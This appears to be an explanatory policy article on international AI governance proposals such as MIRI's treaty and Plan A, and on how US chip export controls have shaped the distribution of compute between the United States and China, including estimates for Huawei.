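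MIRI's proposed treaty would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, as governments already prohibit some nuclear and chemical weapons research. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, since a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

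The restrictions on research may be the least practical part of the treaty. Research is harder to track than chips, which have serial numbers and come from a few factories, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere and write it down in a few pages. The restrictions also assume that people do the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can do much of the work of improving AI, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive.

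Plan A takes almost the opposite approach and requires companies to publish their research, in the hope that they will have less reason to look for better algorithms if they can't keep them secret. It would also have regulators steer progress toward larger training runs, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak. In the comments on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project post that announced the plan, a reader objected that researchers might well find and publish a method efficient enough to make superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to make sharing such ideas a crime. The reply was that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though the project was open to a stricter version if governments had the will and could limit the harm.

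Another participant raised a problem with secrecy that also applies to MIRI's treaty. If American and Chinese officials both learned of an extremely efficient method and kept it from everyone else, each government could run it on a few hidden chips without the other knowing, and counting declared data centers would not prevent this.

### If the deal breaks down

Scher and colleagues hope that world leaders will accept a halt once they understand the danger. Friedman replies that leaders can agree about a danger and still refuse a deal. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up, so Beijing might accept it but Washington might not. Beijing might reject a deal that preserved the American lead.

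*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for lacking a procedure to settle disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American regulators want it banned, so the two presidents shout at each other over the phone until China gives in. In real life, either president could threaten to shut down a large part of the other country's economy. Defenders of the plan replied that better procedures would be welcome and that even an unstructured deal would be better than a race. That may be true, but a government would want to know the procedures before deciding whether to let a rival switch off its chips.

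The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect, because radar can detect a missile launch, while experts might argue for months about whether a training run is dangerous. Friedman adds that a government expecting to lose its foreign data centers might seize or sabotage the other side's first.

According to his essay, the project itself gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Forethought, a research organization, warns that collapse could leave the world worse off than if there had been no deal. Under Plan A, companies keep accumulating chips but don't use them to improve AI as fast as possible. If the deal failed, they could suddenly use all that compute to speed up AI development. Forethought considers this a small drawback if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly have killed everyone, but a serious one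 if the risk was more like 10 percent. The mutual off switches are supposed to prevent such a sudden acceleration, provided they still work when the two governments have fallen out.

MIRI's draft has a milder form of the same problem. It leaves existing chips in place, so a country that withdrew could start a large training run quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay such a run by a decade or more, but the world would also lose the safe uses of AI.

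### Countries that stay out

Both proposals rely on the United States and China to bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join for access to chips and security. Members would pressure the rest with export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort could disrupt a project to build superintelligence. Plan A offers other countries data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth from AI.

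Friedman objects that this treats other countries as passive. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each control an essential part of the chip supply chain, so each could demand a lot before agreeing to anything. Canada and Mongolia might not want to host another country's hostage data centers. But if the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries all joined, a country outside the treaty would have almost nowhere to buy a large cluster.

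Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on AI governance, has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the nuclear treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Belfield's agreement would give countries access to chips if they accepted safeguards on how the chips are used. MIRI's proposed treaty would offer members much the same exchange.

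But the nuclear treaty also let five countries keep their weapons. A chip agreement that followed it closely would let a few countries continue frontier training and focus on keeping others from starting, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop such training everywhere, including in the United States and China. A two-tier agreement would be more likely to win support in Washington and Beijing, but it would do much less to slow AI development in either country. Countries in the lower tier would probably object, as U.S. partners did to the Diffusion Rule.

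## What the controls have done to the distribution of compute

About 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. These estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, data centers and models. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data.

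Compute has gone largely where American policymakers want it to go. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the export controls, because American companies were also outspending everyone else and the data begin in the year of the first rule, which leaves no earlier period for comparison.

### Where the chips are and who uses them

Epoch works mainly from customs records. It can do this because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (Yam News, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, 2026), so most chips cross a border on their way to a buyer. But the records are accurate only if traders declare their shipments honestly. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

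The remaining 18 percent or so covers everyone else, including Europe, Japan, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. The Gulf's share is probably still small. The first approvals for G42 and Humain came to about 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. If the UAE used its full reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year, it would take about 5 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output.

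Southeast Asia is harder to classify because many of its chips serve customers elsewhere. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which favors tighter controls, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them through foreign cloud services (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the figures). By that estimate, more than a fifth of China's compute is outside the country, so a map of chip locations understates the compute Chinese companies can use. IFP forecast that the rented compute would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but that was before BIS restricted such rentals.

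Other estimates of China's total are lower. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, at about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. In April 2026, two writers for the newsletter ChinaTalk made estimates without sharing their numbers. One counted chips and got 2.7 million. The other, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated how much computing Chinese companies need and got 2.8 million.

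That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The second writer worked out that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 percent of the country's chips are working at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The writer considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total anywhere between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

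Individual data centers are easier to measure because satellites can see them. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Horinger is about the same size as the Malaysian cluster that ByteDance was reportedly using.

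Epoch measured and counted the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat they can remove, and used that to estimate how much power the chips draw. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips are inside, but nobody outside Huawei has counted them. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes two rough checks on the power figure, based on the site's electrical substation and its backup generators.

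Another data center in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 123,000 H100-equivalents, which is still only about 11 percent of Colossus 2. Electricity doesn't seem to limit these sites. But Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power, so a Chinese site would have about 40 percent of the compute of an American site with the same electricity supply.

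### Huawei's output and its limits

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, the gap in compute is far wider:

880,000 ÷ 23 million H100-equivalents ≈ 3.8 percent

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei plans to double performance in each of its next two generations, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to have about 17.5 times the performance of Huawei's in 2027, and Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

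Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. IFP puts Chinese output at 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026, but it compares China with all American chip designers, not just Nvidia.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on how many chips Huawei can make. The table gives Epoch's estimate of where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from.

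| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only one chip in six uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

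SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's Ascend chips, has room to make more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that millions of Ascend dies a month would need at most 20,000 wafers, and that SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. But SMIC struggles with quality. ASML doesn't sell China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, so SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's next generation. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips work, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's.

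Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. A Huawei system with 8,192 chips was due at the end of 2026. Such a large system works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighboring chips, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well its software does this. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits in its Ascend chips from 2030, which would fit in more transistors without EUV machines. Nvidia expects to be stacking denser layers by 2028.

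H100-equivalents somewhat understate Huawei's capacity for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory speed. Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch puts Nvidia's 2026 output at nearly 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic but 71 times in memory bandwidth. Huawei's immature software makes the measure overstate its capacity in another respect, because developers get less performance from an Ascend than its specifications indicate.

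### How far behind Chinese models are

China has a tenth of the United States' compute. Even so, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average, according to Epoch estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

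The gap between American and Chinese models may be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that it could reach nine months. On one index that combines many tests, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, although a recent change in the index's method accounts for some of the difference.

IFP has tried to explain why the gap is so small. It estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent. Based on past gains from compute, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence for that share is thin, and Moonshot, one of the Chinese companies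 accused of distillation, attributes its progress to better model design.

In his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026) notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all publicly described the shortage of chips as a major constraint. DeepSeek spent 2026 moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's, although its founder reportedly got far fewer Huawei chips than he wanted. Some companies report more success with Chinese hardware. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

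### How much of the gap the controls caused

Money would have produced a large gap without any controls. Goldman Sachs projected that five big American companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and four big Chinese companies about $102 billion, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*:

764 ÷ 102 ≈ 7.5

If everyone could buy the same chips at the same price, the American companies would still get 7.5 times as much compute. But Chinese companies often have to buy Huawei's chips. On Epoch's rough prices, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the Ascend 950. A China that could buy only from Huawei would therefore be behind by a factor of:

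7.5 × 3.4 ≈ 25

IFP's estimate of a 16-fold gap falls between the two figures, which makes sense for companies that use both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. By this rough calculation, spending explains more of the gap than the controls do.

It probably understates the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy better chips. The 3.4 million chips that companies asked BIS to let them send to China would cost about $102 billion at $30,000 each, as much as the four companies' total projected investment for the year. Some of those requests were surely inflated, since buyers who expect to get only a fraction of what they request have a reason to ask for too much. Raising the money would also be difficult, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

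Another way to approach the question is to ask what would have happened if the United States had sold freely. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, cites an IFP estimate that China would have bought more than 2 million H200s in a year, cutting the American advantage in installed compute from over 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. IFP's model of the lead gives a rough idea of what that means in months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same:

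13 months ÷ 4 ≈ 3.25 months per doubling

A tenfold compute advantage then gives a lead of about 11 months, a fivefold one 7.5 months and a 1.2-fold one less than a month, before accounting for any distillation. Unrestricted chip sales might therefore have shortened the US lead by three to ten months, a wide range that reflects how little anyone knows.

Separate controls on chipmaking equipment explain why Huawei can't fill the gap. In coordination with Washington, the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, before the first AI chip rule. Feith thinks equipment may be the most important export control issue, because a machine lets China make chips for years rather than only adding compute today. He also complains that Japanese and Dutch companies still sell China a great deal of other equipment.

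Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines affect each other. Blocking Nvidia's chips gives Huawei guaranteed customers, and if Huawei's suppliers can also buy good machines, Huawei can use the income to catch up. Selling Nvidia's chips while blocking the machines would take customers from Huawei, as supporters of the H200 sales hoped. But Phillips-Robins points out that selling the chips makes it harder to ask the Dutch to give up their own sales to China.

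Poor enforcement has reduced the effect of both. Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that the TSMC dies Huawei obtained through another company could supply as much compute as 1 million H100s. That is more than Huawei will make in all of 2026. He also noted that Chinese companies had time to stockpile HBM because news of the December 2024 rule leaked that July.

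The Chinese government is also responsible for part of the shortage. It chose not to let in the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong in November 2026, which were equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

### Delay or self-sufficiency

Feith argues that the controls are working. Huawei is falling further behind, Chinese companies complain about shortages, and smugglers take large risks to get American chips, which he calls "signs of a policy that is biting". Amodei agrees, though his company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips.

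Nvidia argues that the controls push China to build its own industry and take customers away from American companies. In May 2026, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market. By then, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new compute, at least on paper, after H20 sales stopped (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

The controls could plausibly help Huawei, because developers who can't get Nvidia's chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work. They find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the next developer has an easier time. Epoch thinks that this process is at an early stage and that Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can.

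Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so it would have pursued its own chips anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that selling China more chips would stop the effort, but the controls may still have sped it up. China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, is on course to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, according to estimates Epoch uses. Huawei has brought forward one of its training chips by nine months. But the AI boom, which is leading memory companies everywhere to expand, could also explain both changes.

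Both sides could be right, because the controls may keep China short of compute until 2030 and leave it with a stronger chip industry afterward. Several developments over the next two years should help show which effect is larger.

Huawei's production in 2027 is perhaps the best test of the controls, because its stock of foreign HBM should be gone by then. If output falls toward 1 percent of Nvidia's, the controls are working about as Epoch predicts. If Huawei keeps its present share using Chinese memory, China is becoming self-sufficient faster than expected. Smuggled memory would make the result harder to interpret, so someone would have to take the chips apart to see who made the memory.

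The rental rule offers a second test. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites the policy analyst Paul Triolo, who told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on data centers abroad than some of their competitors. If these two companies fall behind after the February 2027 deadline while DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei's chips, keeps its pace, the likely reason is lost access to compute. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign compute.

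American companies began blocking distillation more effectively around the same time, which complicates the comparison. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects that, without distillation, developers would struggle first with the updates they make between major models, while a shortage of compute would delay the large training runs that produce the major models.

The main test of Nvidia's claim about lost markets is how Huawei sells outside China. If Huawei starts winning large orders in Southeast Asia or the Gulf from buyers who could have bought Nvidia's chips, the protected Chinese market has helped it become a real competitor. So far, Huawei can't meet demand in China.

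### What the lead is for

Some supporters of the controls want the United States to have a larger lead so that it can slow down without being overtaken. Amodei argues that American companies can pause or pace their work only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that a longer lead gives these companies "breathing room" to make their systems safe. Tim Fist and Saif Khan also argue that a larger lead allows more time for safety.

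The American lead might leave more room to slow down than it seems. By the rough rule that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, American developers who gave up half their compute would lose a little over three months of their lead. Holding finished models back for testing might shorten the lead even less, ChinaTalk argues, because Chinese developers learn so much from American releases that waiting six months longer for each new model would slow their own progress too. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also uses China's dependence to dispute the claim that the United States can't slow down because China would catch up.

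Qian doubts that the United States will ever feel far enough ahead of China to slow down. In Washington she kept hearing that stricter controls would make the country comfortable with doing so, but when she asked how large a lead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. When China trails on some tests, people worried about it focus on another advantage, such as its electricity supply. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", which is an argument for hurrying. Being denied chips may convince Chinese officials that they need to hurry too.

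While chips are scarce, the controls mostly redirect the chips China can't have to American developers, who then move faster. The American lead over China grows partly because American companies build dangerous systems sooner. To use that lead to make time for safety, the United States would still have to slow its own companies.
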